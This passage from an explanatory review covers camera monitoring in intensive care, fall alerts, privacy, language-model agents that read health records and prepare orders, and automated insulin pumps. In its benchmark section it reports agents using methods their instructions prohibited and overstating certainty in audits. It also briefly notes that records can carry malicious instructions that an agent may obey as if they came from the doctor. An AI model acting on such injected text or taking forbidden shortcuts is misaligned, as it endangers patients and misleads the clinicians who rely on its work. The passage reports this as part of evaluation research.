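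The pattern fits hypoactive delirium, the quiet form, which is the most common in intensive care and the one that occasional bedside tests most often miss. But other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern. Deep sedation appeared in 5.0% of sedation checks in the delirium group and 2.0% in the other group. Staff who touch a patient more often may also block the cameras more, which would hide small movements. The analysis compares whole stays, so it does not show whether patients became less active before, during or after their delirium. The researchers suggest comparing the same patient's days with and without a positive test, which would be more informative.

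The TRACER team did not try to identify individual patients with delirium, so TRACER has no AUC to compare with that of Mount Sinai's model. Gaps in the video would make such a test harder. Of the 1,243 patients who met all the other conditions, the team excluded more than three-quarters: 782 because the video was incomplete and 181 because a camera was not centred on the bed. A live system would have to cope with both problems.

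Zhang and colleagues did try to predict delirium, but from far less information. They put sensors in the rooms of 309 patients in nine intensive care units at the University of Florida's hospital for up to seven days. For each day and night, they reduced the sound to seven measures of loudness and the light to an average. The best model used sound alone and reached an AUC of 0.80. Sustained loud daytime noise raised the predicted risk. Light alone was only moderately useful for prediction.

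Several features of the study probably make that figure too favourable. The test group had 62 patients, and 0.80 was the best result among ten prediction windows ranging from one day to 28. The researchers filled missing days with zeros. Since the sensors stopped when a patient left intensive care, the zeros could indicate how long the patient had stayed, and patients with delirium tend to stay longer. The listed exclusions also don't cover patients who were already delirious while the sensors were running, so the model may have detected existing delirium in some patients rather than predicted it.

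Noise may be a result of illness as well as a cause of delirium, because a very sick patient has more alarms and more staff around the bed. Quieter rooms might still prevent delirium, but it would take a trial to show this. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the model on new patients during live care.

### Why the Stanford team chose questions over alerts

Durante and colleagues built TRACER to answer questions about the past instead of sending alerts, because intensive care staff already hear more alarms than they can respond to. Their data support this choice. For the median patient without delirium, the model detected "grabbing medical equipment" in 10.2% of minutes, or about 147 minutes a day. Sending an alert for each of those minutes would mean one about every ten minutes for such a patient, and many would be for somebody harmlessly touching a tube.

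Errors are also easier to catch when clinicians ask questions. TRACER runs inside a video viewer with a timeline of actions and a chat panel. The clinician can see which tools the agent used and click on any time it cites to watch that minute. The agent can also reply that the evidence is insufficient, whereas in the multiple-choice test it always had to pick an answer. On the scales used earlier, TRACER is an A1 system at M1, since the team has shown it to nurses and doctors but has tested it only on old recordings.

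The drawback is that somebody has to ask about a patient. Quiet delirium goes unnoticed because these patients give staff no reason to worry, so staff are also unlikely to ask about them. A daily summary for every patient might be a reasonable compromise, but the team did not test one.

### Timing operations and warning of falls

Camera systems can more easily detect large, unambiguous events, such as a patient entering or leaving an operating room. In *Aimbient AI Automates OR Documentation Across Specialties With Human-Level Accuracy*, Jasmine Pennic (2026) reports on a *JAMA Surgery* study that tested automatic timing of these two events. Over eight months, researchers at Stanford Medicine compared the times recorded by Aimbient's system with those entered by nurses in 14 operating rooms and one procedure room. Reviewers who did not know which times came from which source watched the video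 to establish the true times.

The study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the system and the nurses. The nurses made their entries five to six minutes after the event on average, though they apparently filled in the right time. Their entries, unlike the system's, became less accurate at night and during long transplant operations. Prompt timestamps can help cleaners and the next surgical team get ready sooner. The study did not measure whether hospitals completed more operations or patients did better. Its results also don't apply to the much harder task of recognizing anatomy during surgery.

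Pennic's article calls the study independent, but Stanford and the company have close ties. Aimbient, then called Surgical Safety Technologies, thanked Stanford Medicine for helping to develop and test the software link that writes the times into hospital records. The company's founder, Teodor Grantcharov, was a professor of surgery at Stanford and a senior quality officer at its hospitals, according to a 2023 article by the American College of Surgeons. The results may still be right, but a team without such ties should repeat the test.

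Fall alerts are more demanding because the warning has to come before the fall. Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in the US state of Georgia, uses a LiDAR sensor from a company called VirtuSense instead of an ordinary camera. In Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026), VirtuSense's founder, Deepak Gaddipati, estimates that the sensor can detect signs that some patients are about to get up 30 to 60 seconds before they do. The device alerts staff and tells the patient that help is on the way. The alert is an A1 function, but the spoken message is closer to A3 because no nurse confirms it. The message is also untrue if every nurse is busy with another patient.

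One pilot unit recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury, and Emory then extended the system to five more hospitals. Health Data Management gives no numbers and mentions no comparison unit, so the unit was presumably compared with its own earlier record. Emory also worked on how nurses would respond to the alerts, so the results don't separate the sensor's effect from that of the new routine.

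A single ward has too few falls for a before-and-after comparison to show much. At four falls per 1,000 patient-days, a 30-bed ward that is full all year has about 44 falls. Even if nothing on the ward changed, chance alone would reduce the next year's total by a quarter or more (at least 11 falls) about one time in eight.

Hospitals make the problem worse when they pick the wards with the worst records for a pilot. The Nebraska Hospital Association reports that Lakeside Hospital ran a 12-month pilot on all 60 beds of two units chosen for their high past numbers, apparently of falls. If ten identical wards average 20 falls a year, the ward with the most falls in any one year will typically have about 27, and the next year it will probably be back near 20. A device installed in between would seem to have prevented about a quarter of the falls, even if it had no effect.

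Companies claim much larger effects. Fred Pennic (2026), in *LeanTaaS Acquires LookDeep Health to Connect In-Room Vision AI with Hospital Operations*, repeats a claim that ward cameras cut falls by 70%, but gives no comparison to judge it by. A trial described in Veeva's *Predictive analytics and computer visualization enhances patient safety to prevent falls* would compare methods directly, with one hospital unit using an alert based on records, another using cameras and a third using both. But with only one unit for each method, any difference could come from the staff or patients on that unit.

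Neither Emory's pilot nor the Korean camera study described earlier has established that alerts prevent falls. Better trials would randomize many wards and measure other outcomes besides falls. Patients who never leave their beds rarely fall, but they lose strength, so an alert that leads nurses to keep people in bed would lower the fall rate while making some patients frailer.

### Who gets recorded, and who agreed to it

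All these systems record people continuously, a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. The problem differs between the three settings.

Intensive care patients may be unconscious, sedated or confused, and most did not plan their stay. Zhang and colleagues obtained consent from patients or their legal representatives. Getting consent is possible in a study of 309 people, but harder when cameras run in every room from the moment of admission. A patient who recovers may also disagree with a relative's decision to consent. Durante and colleagues had approval from Stanford's ethics board. They list consent, staff surveillance and fairness as questions hospitals must resolve before using such a system, but do not discuss them further.

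The recordings also include visitors. Two of the published sample questions for TRACER are about when family members came into the room or whether a patient spoke with them. Software can therefore search for a visitor's arrival even though the visitor may not have signed a consent form.

Many operations are planned, so patients can often agree in advance to being recorded in the operating room. They are unconscious and partly undressed while the cameras record them. Staff are recorded every working day, and those who refuse may have to change jobs.

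Cameras at home record spouses, visiting friends and paid carers. The places where people most need help, such as the bathroom, are also the most private. Residents cannot get away from the system by being discharged, as hospital patients can. People with dementia may lose the ability to reconsider a decision they made earlier.

Data about patients often describes staff too. TRACER's finding that clinicians touched patients with delirium more often comes from a minute-by-minute log of contact, which a manager could also use to compare nurses. Loo, Mcglennen and colleagues have already made such comparisons in operating rooms, using wall cameras to compare how individual clinicians' knee replacement cases ran between September 2022 and March 2025 (*Measuring provider-level differences in perioperative workflow using computer vision-based artificial intelligence*). Houston Methodist's *Ambient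 Intelligence* presents cameras and sensors as a way to improve workflow, communication and scheduling in operating rooms.

These uses can help patients. For example, finding out why some operations start late can shorten everyone's wait. In the article by the American College of Surgeons, Grantcharov says his recording system is meant to reduce errors, not to assign blame. But that depends on how people use the data. A new manager could use the same equipment to assign blame, and a lawyer may ask for the recordings.

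Hospitals also find new uses for the equipment once it is installed. When Emory Healthcare (2025) announced plans to install the VirtuSense system in eight inpatient units, its chief information officer said the technology could also support consultations, interpreting and family visits. These services are useful, but a patient who agreed to a fall sensor may not have agreed to all of them.

TRACER answers questions about the past instead of sending alerts. This reduces the burden on nurses, but it adds a privacy risk because the hospital must store days of video of each patient. A system that only sends alerts can delete its images soon afterwards, as the Korean one does.

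### What the privacy measures lose

One remedy is to delete the video after the first step and keep only the written records. Durante and colleagues ran a test that shows roughly how this would affect performance. Without the tool that returns to the video, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 76.9% to 69.9%, and its score on brief events fell from 54.5% to 39.4%. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B did no worse without the tool, scoring 59.2% compared with 57.9% with it. The written records remain sensitive because they still list when a patient moved, spoke or had visitors.

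Another remedy is to process the video on the hospital's own computers so that it never goes to an outside company. At present, this means missing many more events. The test of 15 actions included four small open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run itself. The best of them, Qwen3.5 9B, found 34.8% of the real actions, with about 9 false detections for every 100 real actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 61%. Qwen's overall accuracy was 79.7%, only two percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer.

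The loss comes mostly from the video step. The open-weight Gemma-4 31B did better as the agent than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite when both worked from the same records. A hospital could therefore run the agent locally with little loss, but an outside supplier would still process the video. The TRACER scores in the table all used minute-by-minute records made by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so none of them measures a fully local system. Larger open-weight models might narrow the gap in the video step, but the team tested none above nine billion parameters there.

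Blurring protects people from casual viewers. The skeleton figures in the Korean system's blurred video are enough to show that somebody is on the floor. But a blurred face no longer shows pain, or whether a patient is looking at a visitor or mouthing words, which are both on TRACER's list of actions. Blurring also does little to hide a patient's identity from someone who knows the room number and the date. If the software needs a clear image first and blurs only what staff see, the clear image still exists for a time.

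Depth-only images leave out most facial detail from the start, though height and gait can still identify a person. Emory's use of LiDAR suggests that shape and position may be enough to detect that a patient is about to leave the bed. But a depth image may not distinguish a phone from a piece of tubing, and the Stanford patients with and without delirium differed most in their use of everyday objects. A hospital that switched to depth images would probably lose the information that looks most useful for detecting delirium.

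Recording sound involves a similar trade-off between privacy and detail. Zhang and colleagues kept only measures of loudness, so nobody can recover a conversation from their data, but the researchers also cannot tell whether a noise was an alarm, a visitor laughing or a confused patient shouting for help.

Designers can discard more data when a system has less to describe. A bed-exit alarm can work without faces, speech or storage, but a system meant to answer any question about a patient's stay becomes less capable with each restriction. None of these technical measures prevents the surveillance of staff. A manager can compare surgeons using only event times and the duty roster, even if the software has blurred or deleted every image. Only rules about who may use the data, and for what, can limit this surveillance.

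## Language-model agents that read records and prepare orders

Risk scores and cameras can alert staff that a patient needs attention, but somebody still has to look up the details and arrange the response. In the fall example, software did part of this work by drafting a toilet visit for a nurse to approve. A language-model agent does this kind of work by calling software tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. TRACER works this way but only answers questions, while other agents can also prepare or place orders in the EHR.

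### How the loop works

Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, built a simulated EHR in which agents carry out tasks that two doctors wrote. In one task, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium level and orders a supplement if it is low. The dose matters because both too little and too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heartbeat. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives the doctor's request, along with the current time, the codes for the potassium test and the medicine, and a dosing rule.
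2. It writes a request for the patient's potassium results. The program around the model, called the orchestrator, sends the request to the EHR and adds the reply to the model's input.
3. The model reads the result and works out whether the patient needs potassium. If so, it writes an order.
4. It ends the task with a short answer to the doctor.

The agent can request more data, up to a limit of eight rounds. Its requests use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data that most commercial EHRs support, so developers could connect a similar agent to a real hospital's records.

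The model only produces text. Whether an order reaches a patient depends on how the orchestrator and the EHR handle that text, and a hospital can set the agent's permissions in those systems.

### One potassium order under three permissions

The benchmark's dosing rule is 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) by mouth for every 0.1 mEq per litre that the level is below 3.5.

Dose = 10 mEq × (3.5 − potassium level) / 0.1

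A patient with a level of 3.2 would therefore get 30 mEq.

An agent with read access can look up the 3.2 and tell the doctor that the rule gives 30 mEq. The doctor still has to enter the order, so this is an A1 system. If the agent reads last week's result by mistake, the doctor gets wrong advice, but no order exists yet.

An agent with draft access fills in the order and leaves it unsigned. This is A2, because nobody gives the potassium until the doctor signs. Drafting saves the doctor more time, but the doctor can now approve a wrong dose with one click, so safety depends partly on how carefully clinicians review drafts.

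If the agent is allowed to execute orders, an order becomes active as soon as the agent submits it. Nobody has to approve the order, though a pharmacist or nurse may still notice a mistake. The hospital could limit such an A3 system by blocking doses above a maximum, orders based on an old result, second orders for the same result, and orders for patients whose kidneys cannot clear extra potassium.

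Limits on an agent's actions are more reliable when they are enforced outside the model. If the agent's account cannot sign orders, a model error cannot produce a signed order. A prompt telling the model not to sign orders is less reliable, because models do not always follow instructions. In MedAgentBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its requests in extra formatting that the prompt had ruled out.

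### How errors accumulate

If each step of an n-step task succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step task with 97% reliability at each step succeeds about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

| Reliability of each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 27 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 91% | 74% | 44% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 76% |
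| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly, because some steps are harder than others. The best model in the original MedAgentBench tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed all one-step tasks, 82% of two-step tasks and 23% of those with three or more steps. Under the formula, an 82% success rate over two steps implies about 90% per step and 74% over three.

The long tasks are apparently those in which the agent should order something only if a laboratory result, such as a potassium level, calls for it. If so, the published figures imply that the model got all 60 of the simpler recording and ordering tasks right, but only 21 of the 90 conditional ones. Deciding whether to act seems to have caused the model more trouble than the number of steps.

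An agent can succeed more often than the formula predicts if a check catches an error before the next step builds on it. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and gives the agent one more try. The reliability of each step then rises from 97% to about 99.3%, and a ten-step task succeeds 93% of the time.

The check's errors have to be independent of the agent's. A short program that recalculates the dose will catch an arithmetic mistake, and an EHR that rejects a malformed order gives the agent a chance to correct it. But if the same model rereads the same outdated potassium result, it will probably make the same mistake, and the success rate will stay near 74%.

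### From single orders to whole consultations

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks in ten categories, based on the records of 100 Stanford patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed 69.67% of them. It did much better on the half that only required reading the record (85%) than on the half that could require writing to it (54%).

Later agents have nearly solved this benchmark. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached 91% on a second version, which gave the agent new instructions, worked examples, simpler tools and a memory. The memory adds an instruction after each failure, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. Because the tasks are variations on ten types, a lesson from one failure can help with the next task of the same type. The score may overstate how well the agent would do other kinds of work.

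Researchers have responded with harder tests. In October 2026 Stanford HAI published *Measuring What Medical AI Can Actually Do*, in which Nigam Shah and Jonathan Chen look back on three years of building increasingly hard and realistic benchmarks. Chen was senior author on MedAgentBench and worked on a much harder successor.

That successor is *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks are based on real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The agent has to search the record, reach a clinical judgement, create orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The simulated EHR carries out the orders, and the graders then check the record.

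The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, fully completed 46% of the tasks in a single run. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 57% of the tasks and every time on 28%. If each task had the same 46% chance of success and the runs were independent, those figures would be about 85% and 10%. The model therefore solves some tasks fairly reliably and fails others repeatedly. Running it three times and keeping the best result would add at most 11 percentage points.

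Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checks across the 12 models. Liu and colleagues examined the two best models more closely and found few plainly wrong conclusions. More often, the agent took a broadly correct approach but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Such omissions can be harder for a doctor to notice than errors, because the doctor has to realize that something is missing from the draft.

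*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including newer models, on 75 tasks such as correcting X-ray reports, finding abnormalities in scans and auditing records for errors. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3%, five tasks more than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which each completed 50.7%. Some tasks combine several questions and count as complete only if every answer is right. None of the tasks involves placing an order, so these scores do not show whether the newest models would do better on PhysicianBench.

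### Whether agents understand an intensive care stay

An intensive care patient's condition can change several times a day, so an agent has to keep revising its view of the patient. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this using 94 stays from a public database of hospital records. Each stay was divided into half-hour windows, and senior intensive care doctors assessed 930 of these windows after reading the whole stay, including what happened later. The agents saw only the record up to that point.

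The benchmark has four parts:

- **Patient status:** whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating.
- **Acute problems:** what needs active management now.
- **Recommended actions:** what would probably help within the next hour.
- **Red flags:** actions that could harm this patient at this moment. The researchers compare the agent's recommendations with this list.

Shen and colleagues did not assume that whatever the staff did was the right answer, although earlier benchmarks usually had. The findings supported this choice, since the doctors judged 5% of 2,196 recorded actions potentially harmful, and 10% of the windows contained at least one such action.

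The researchers gave each model the record in several ways, including as the full history, as the five past windows that a search rated most relevant, and through a memory system called ICU-Evo. ICU-Evo keeps recent readings, trends, a log of critical events, a summary of the stay and a set of hypotheses about the patient. The table gives percentages, which for problems and actions are the share of the doctors' items that appeared among the agent's top five.

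| Model and what it received | Status correct | Problems found | Actions found | Recommendations that were red flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 29.8 | 30.8 | 15.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five windows | 40.2 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ICU-Evo | 45.9 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 29.4 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4, five windows | 28.8 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 23.4 |
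| GPT-5.4, ICU-Evo | 31.2 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, full history | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, five windows | 31.5 | 21.1 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, ICU-Evo | 25.3 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 11.7 |

The status scores are very low. "Stable" was the most common of the three answers, so an agent that always gave it would be right at least a third of the time. GPT-5.4 and Qwen did not reach that level in any of these set-ups.

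With ICU-Evo, all three models found more of the problems and actions on the doctors' lists, but nearly half of GPT-5.4's recommendations were red flags. Many of the harmful ones concerned blood pressure medicines, fluids, blood thinners, ventilation or sedation. The agents tended to recognize part of a syndrome and recommend the full set of standard treatments before ruling out reasons not to give them. An agent allowed to carry out its own recommendations could start several of those treatments at once.

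Advice can be more complete without being more harmful, though. When the researchers removed the hypotheses from Gemini's memory, the model found 35.7% of the actions and only 8.8% of its recommendations were red flags, both better than the figures for the five-window search. However, removing any other single part of the memory reduced the harmful share by about as much, which is hard to explain, and the team ran each set-up only once.

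The hypotheses also illustrate a second problem, which Shen and colleagues call anchoring, where the agent keeps its early view of a patient even when later readings contradict it. The agent held about six hypotheses per patient, and 80% of them predicted something unusual, such as poor tolerance of treatment. Removing the hypotheses raised Qwen's chance of naming at least one suitable action from 53% to 60%.

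Part of the agents' poor performance comes from the design of the test. When Gemini could read the record of the entire stay, its labels for patient status agreed almost perfectly with the doctors'. Shen and colleagues conclude that the agents have enough medical knowledge but struggle to combine evidence over time. That may be right, but anyone who reads the whole record also knows how the stay ended. Some of the correct answers may have been impossible to work out at the time, even for an expert. The study did not ask doctors to do the tasks with the same limited information, so it cannot show how far the agents are behind doctors.

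### Mistakes that a completed task can hide

Most of these scores depend on the final output. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests should also cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and resource use. Several kinds of error support this argument.

An agent may enter an order under the wrong patient's number. If the order, such as one for 30 mEq of potassium, is otherwise valid, the EHR may accept it. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Klang and colleagues (2026) in which clinical agents acted without noticing errors in patient identity. One safeguard is for the orchestrator to restrict the agent to the chart the doctor has open and refuse orders for anyone else.

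In PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one. Agents also recommended actions in their notes without creating the orders for them, which was the main type of failure in carrying out orders. The next doctor to read such a note could reasonably assume that the patient was already getting the treatment.

An agent may draft an order from outdated results. The potassium task asks for the most recent result, which may be days old, while some other tasks set an age limit, such as 24 hours. Even a fresh result can go out of date while a draft waits for a signature, for example if a nurse gives potassium in the meantime. Neither MedAgentBench nor PhysicianBench tests this, because no one else changes the record while the agent works. A hospital could have the EHR repeat the lookup when the order is signed.

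**Actions beyond the permission given.** *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agents on audits of 750 real cases. The agents had to decide whether the care met a given policy, and could answer that the evidence was missing or ambiguous. Every agent gave a definite answer more often than the evidence allowed. Up to one in five correct verdicts relied on a method the case authors had prohibited. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, according to Scale Labs, and was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower when the graders penalized prohibited shortcuts. These were audits of past care, so nobody was at risk, but an agent that takes shortcuts in an audit may also take them when it places orders.

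The record can also contain malicious instructions that the model follows as if they came from the doctor, which is another reason to keep permissions narrow.

An agent can also place different orders for the same patient from one run to the next. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs, using two small open-weight models at two randomness settings. At the higher setting, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. It placed an order in some runs but not others in 26 tasks, and recorded a different code, value or dose in 28. The benchmark scores don't show much of this variation, because all five runs were marked as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks.

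Reducing the randomness made the orders more consistent, but they still differed between runs in 11 of the 21 tasks where the model placed any, although their clinical content did not. Some runs sent the order to an address where the EHR would have rejected it. The agent still received a success message, because MedAgentBench only checks that software can read the orders and never passes them to its simulated EHR.

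These models were weak, with average success rates between 18% and 31%, so the figures do not apply to leading models. The figures are still relevant to hospitals that run small models on their own computers.

### What hospitals are running

Hospitals often start by using agents for administration or documents, where mistakes are easier to reverse than a dose of medicine. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has begun a 15-month programme with the software company Hyland and Amazon Web Services. Its agents will run alongside the manual processes so that staff can compare the results before relying on the agents. The first will match suppliers' statements with invoices, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026). This is a cautious start, but success with invoices will be little evidence of how safely an agent could handle prescriptions.

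Chinese hospitals are already using similar systems with patients. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, a model that doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital helped develop. During a consultation, it retrieves the patient's history and offers suggestions. The doctor makes the final decision, so it is an A1 system. The hospital reports that more than 30 other major hospitals and 46 community health centres have it. Some doctors were reluctant to use it at first because a response could take 20 to 40 seconds while the patient waited.

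West China Hospital in Chengdu says its documentation agent produced more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours. That is about 16 minutes per record. China Daily gives no figures for how many records contained errors or how long doctors spent correcting them, so the true saving could be smaller.

It is harder to tell how common such agents are elsewhere. *Hospitals Face Risks as AI Begins Executing Tasks* (Yesil, 2026) cites a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders in which 28% had agents in regular use and 44% were running pilots. Yesil does not name the survey. His examples include scheduling and billing, so the figures probably overstate the use of agents in treatment. In the same survey, 72% of organizations reported AI tools that staff had introduced without approval, and a hospital cannot limit the permissions of an agent it does not know about.

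*An Efficient Interaction Human-AI Synergy System* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care assistant that answers doctors' spoken questions about a patient. A camera reads the numbers off the bedside monitors, software converts them into a structured record, and a language model answers from that record. The team demonstrated it on a simulated bedside, so it is at M1. The camera allows the system to use monitors that cannot share data directly, but adds a step that can fail. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier screen-reading system that was over 97% accurate. If each reading is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, an answer that draws on ten readings has about a one in four chance of including a wrong one, even if the language model makes no mistakes.

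## Devices that measure and adjust treatment automatically

Hospitals mostly keep a person between the patient and a language-model agent, which can choose among thousands of possible orders. Some devices with a much narrower job already act alone. An automatic insulin pump repeatedly measures the wearer's blood sugar and adjusts the dose, day and night, without waiting for anyone's approval. This arrangement, called a closed loop, puts the pump at A3 on the action scale.

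### How feedback control works

A closed loop needs a target, such as a blood glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A sensor measures the actual level, a program called the controller calculates a dose from the difference, and an actuator, such as a pump or a ventilator, delivers it. Because the next measurement includes the effect of the last dose, the controller can also correct for things nobody entered into it, such as an infection or a long walk.

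Many controllers use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, which is common in industrial machinery. Hu and Li (2015), in *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, apply it to insulin. One standard way to write it is:

Infusion rate = U₀ + P × e + I × ∫e dt + D × de/dt

Here e is the measured glucose minus the target, and U₀ is the basal rate, the background insulin a person needs between meals. P, I and D are constants that the designer tunes. The proportional term responds to how far glucose is from the target now. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small excess that persists for hours eventually raises the dose. The derivative term responds to how fast glucose is changing. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 120, and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. If D is 30 times P, the proportional term (60P) and the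 derivative term (−60P) cancel out. Ignoring the integral term, the pump returns to the basal rate although glucose is still well above the target.

The first approved automated insulin system, in 2016, used a PID controller that adjusted insulin delivery every five minutes, according to Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. The system also accounted for insulin already delivered, because the PID formula alone can easily give too much.

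### Why delay leads to overdosing

Insulin delivered under the skin works slowly. In *Coming of age*, a review of the technology, Thabit and Hovorka (2016) report that rapid-acting insulin peaks in the blood half an hour to two hours after a dose and acts for three to five hours. The sensor adds a lag of 5 to 15 minutes because it sits in the fluid between cells, not in a blood vessel.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 80 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. Glucose is 200 and the target is 120, so one unit is the right dose. An hour later only a quarter of the effect has appeared, and the sensor reads 180. A controller that ignores the first dose calculates that glucose is still 60 too high and gives another 0.75 units. Together the two doses will lower glucose by 140, to 60 mg/dL. That is hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, seizures and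 coma. A device that repeated this calculation every five minutes would give far more excess insulin.

The remedy is to subtract the insulin that is still active, known as insulin on board:

Dose = (glucose − target) / 80 − active insulin

After an hour, 0.75 of the first unit is still active, so the next dose is 60/80 − 0.75 = 0, and glucose settles at 120 without more insulin. The pump needs the right value for how long insulin lasts in this person. If it is set to two hours instead of four, it calculates that only 0.5 units are active, gives another 0.25, and glucose ends up at 100. If the duration is set too long, the pump gives too little insulin and glucose stays high.

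Hu and Li tested a related safeguard, which reduces the infusion whenever the estimated active insulin exceeds a ceiling. In a simulated patient eating three meals, the lowest glucose level was 72.6 mg/dL with the ceiling and 41.8 without it. The ceiling raised the highest level only slightly, from 210.7 to 214.8. Computer simulations like these illustrate the mechanism but cannot establish how safe a pump is for people.

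The other main approach, model predictive control, deals with delay more directly. A mathematical model forecasts glucose under different infusion rates, and the controller picks the rate with the best forecast. The model therefore has to predict insulin's effect on glucose correctly. In a talk listed in UCSF's *Seminar Series*, the Stanford statistician Emily Fox warned that a model trained on ordinary records can predict glucose accurately and still respond nonsensically to a simulated dose. For instance, people take insulin before meals, so a model could learn that glucose rises after insulin. Her team addresses this by building known physiology into the model and penalizing it for ranking treatment effects in the wrong order.

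### Automated insulin delivery at home

Most automated insulin systems on the market are hybrids. They adjust background insulin on their own, but the wearer still requests a dose before eating, because a meal raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it.

Trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomized trials of one commercial system in type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial by Wadwa and colleagues in very young children, most of whom started using the system in a remote session. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues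 (2025) studied adults with type 2, the more common form of the disease, with funding from the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* covers a Cambridge trial of a fully automatic system in people on dialysis.

| Participants | Evidence | Extra time in range, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, all ages | Seven pooled trials | 11.8 (9.5 to 14.0) |
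| Type 1 diabetes, aged 2 to 5 | 102 children, 13 weeks | 12.4 (9.5 to 15.3) |
| Type 2 diabetes treated with insulin | 319 adults, 13 weeks | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Type 2 diabetes, on dialysis | 26 adults, two 20-day periods | 15.1 (8.0 to 22.2) |

A gain of 12 points means nearly three more hours a day in range. The results agree across ages, diseases and comparison treatments, which makes this some of the strongest evidence for any clinical machine that acts without confirmation. Still, *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* reports that adults averaged 70.8% of time in range across 37 trials of seven commercial systems, which leaves them out of range for about seven hours a day.

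The trials are too small and short to show much about rare emergencies. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025) followed 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 with type 1 diabetes, about half on closed loops and half on pumps with a sensor but no automatic control. Per 1,000 patients a year, the closed-loop group had fewer comas from low blood sugar (6.2 against 9.1) but more cases of ketoacidosis (17.4 against 9.6), in which a severe lack of insulin turns the blood acidic.

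It isn't clear why closed-loop users had more ketoacidosis. A blocked tube can cause it by keeping insulin from reaching the patient, but the comparison group also wore pumps. People may check less often when a machine controls their insulin. Doctors may also have offered closed loops to patients who were already struggling in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The excess was largest among those with poor long-term glucose control, with 52.5 cases per 1,000 a year on closed loops against 15.3 without. According to the German Center for Diabetes Research (DZD), the researchers advise patients to monitor their ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis.

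Insulin delivery was a good candidate for automation because the task is small. The controller has one main variable, glucose, which a sensor reads every one to five minutes. The pump can only give insulin or withhold it, and Thabit and Hovorka note that many algorithms cap the infusion rate or the active insulin, or stop delivery when glucose is low or falling. If the sensor fails, the pump has a reasonably safe fallback in the preset basal rate that the wearer would otherwise have used all day. That rate can still be wrong, since insulin needs sometimes range from a third of the planned amount to three times as much. In the dialysis trial, the only severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

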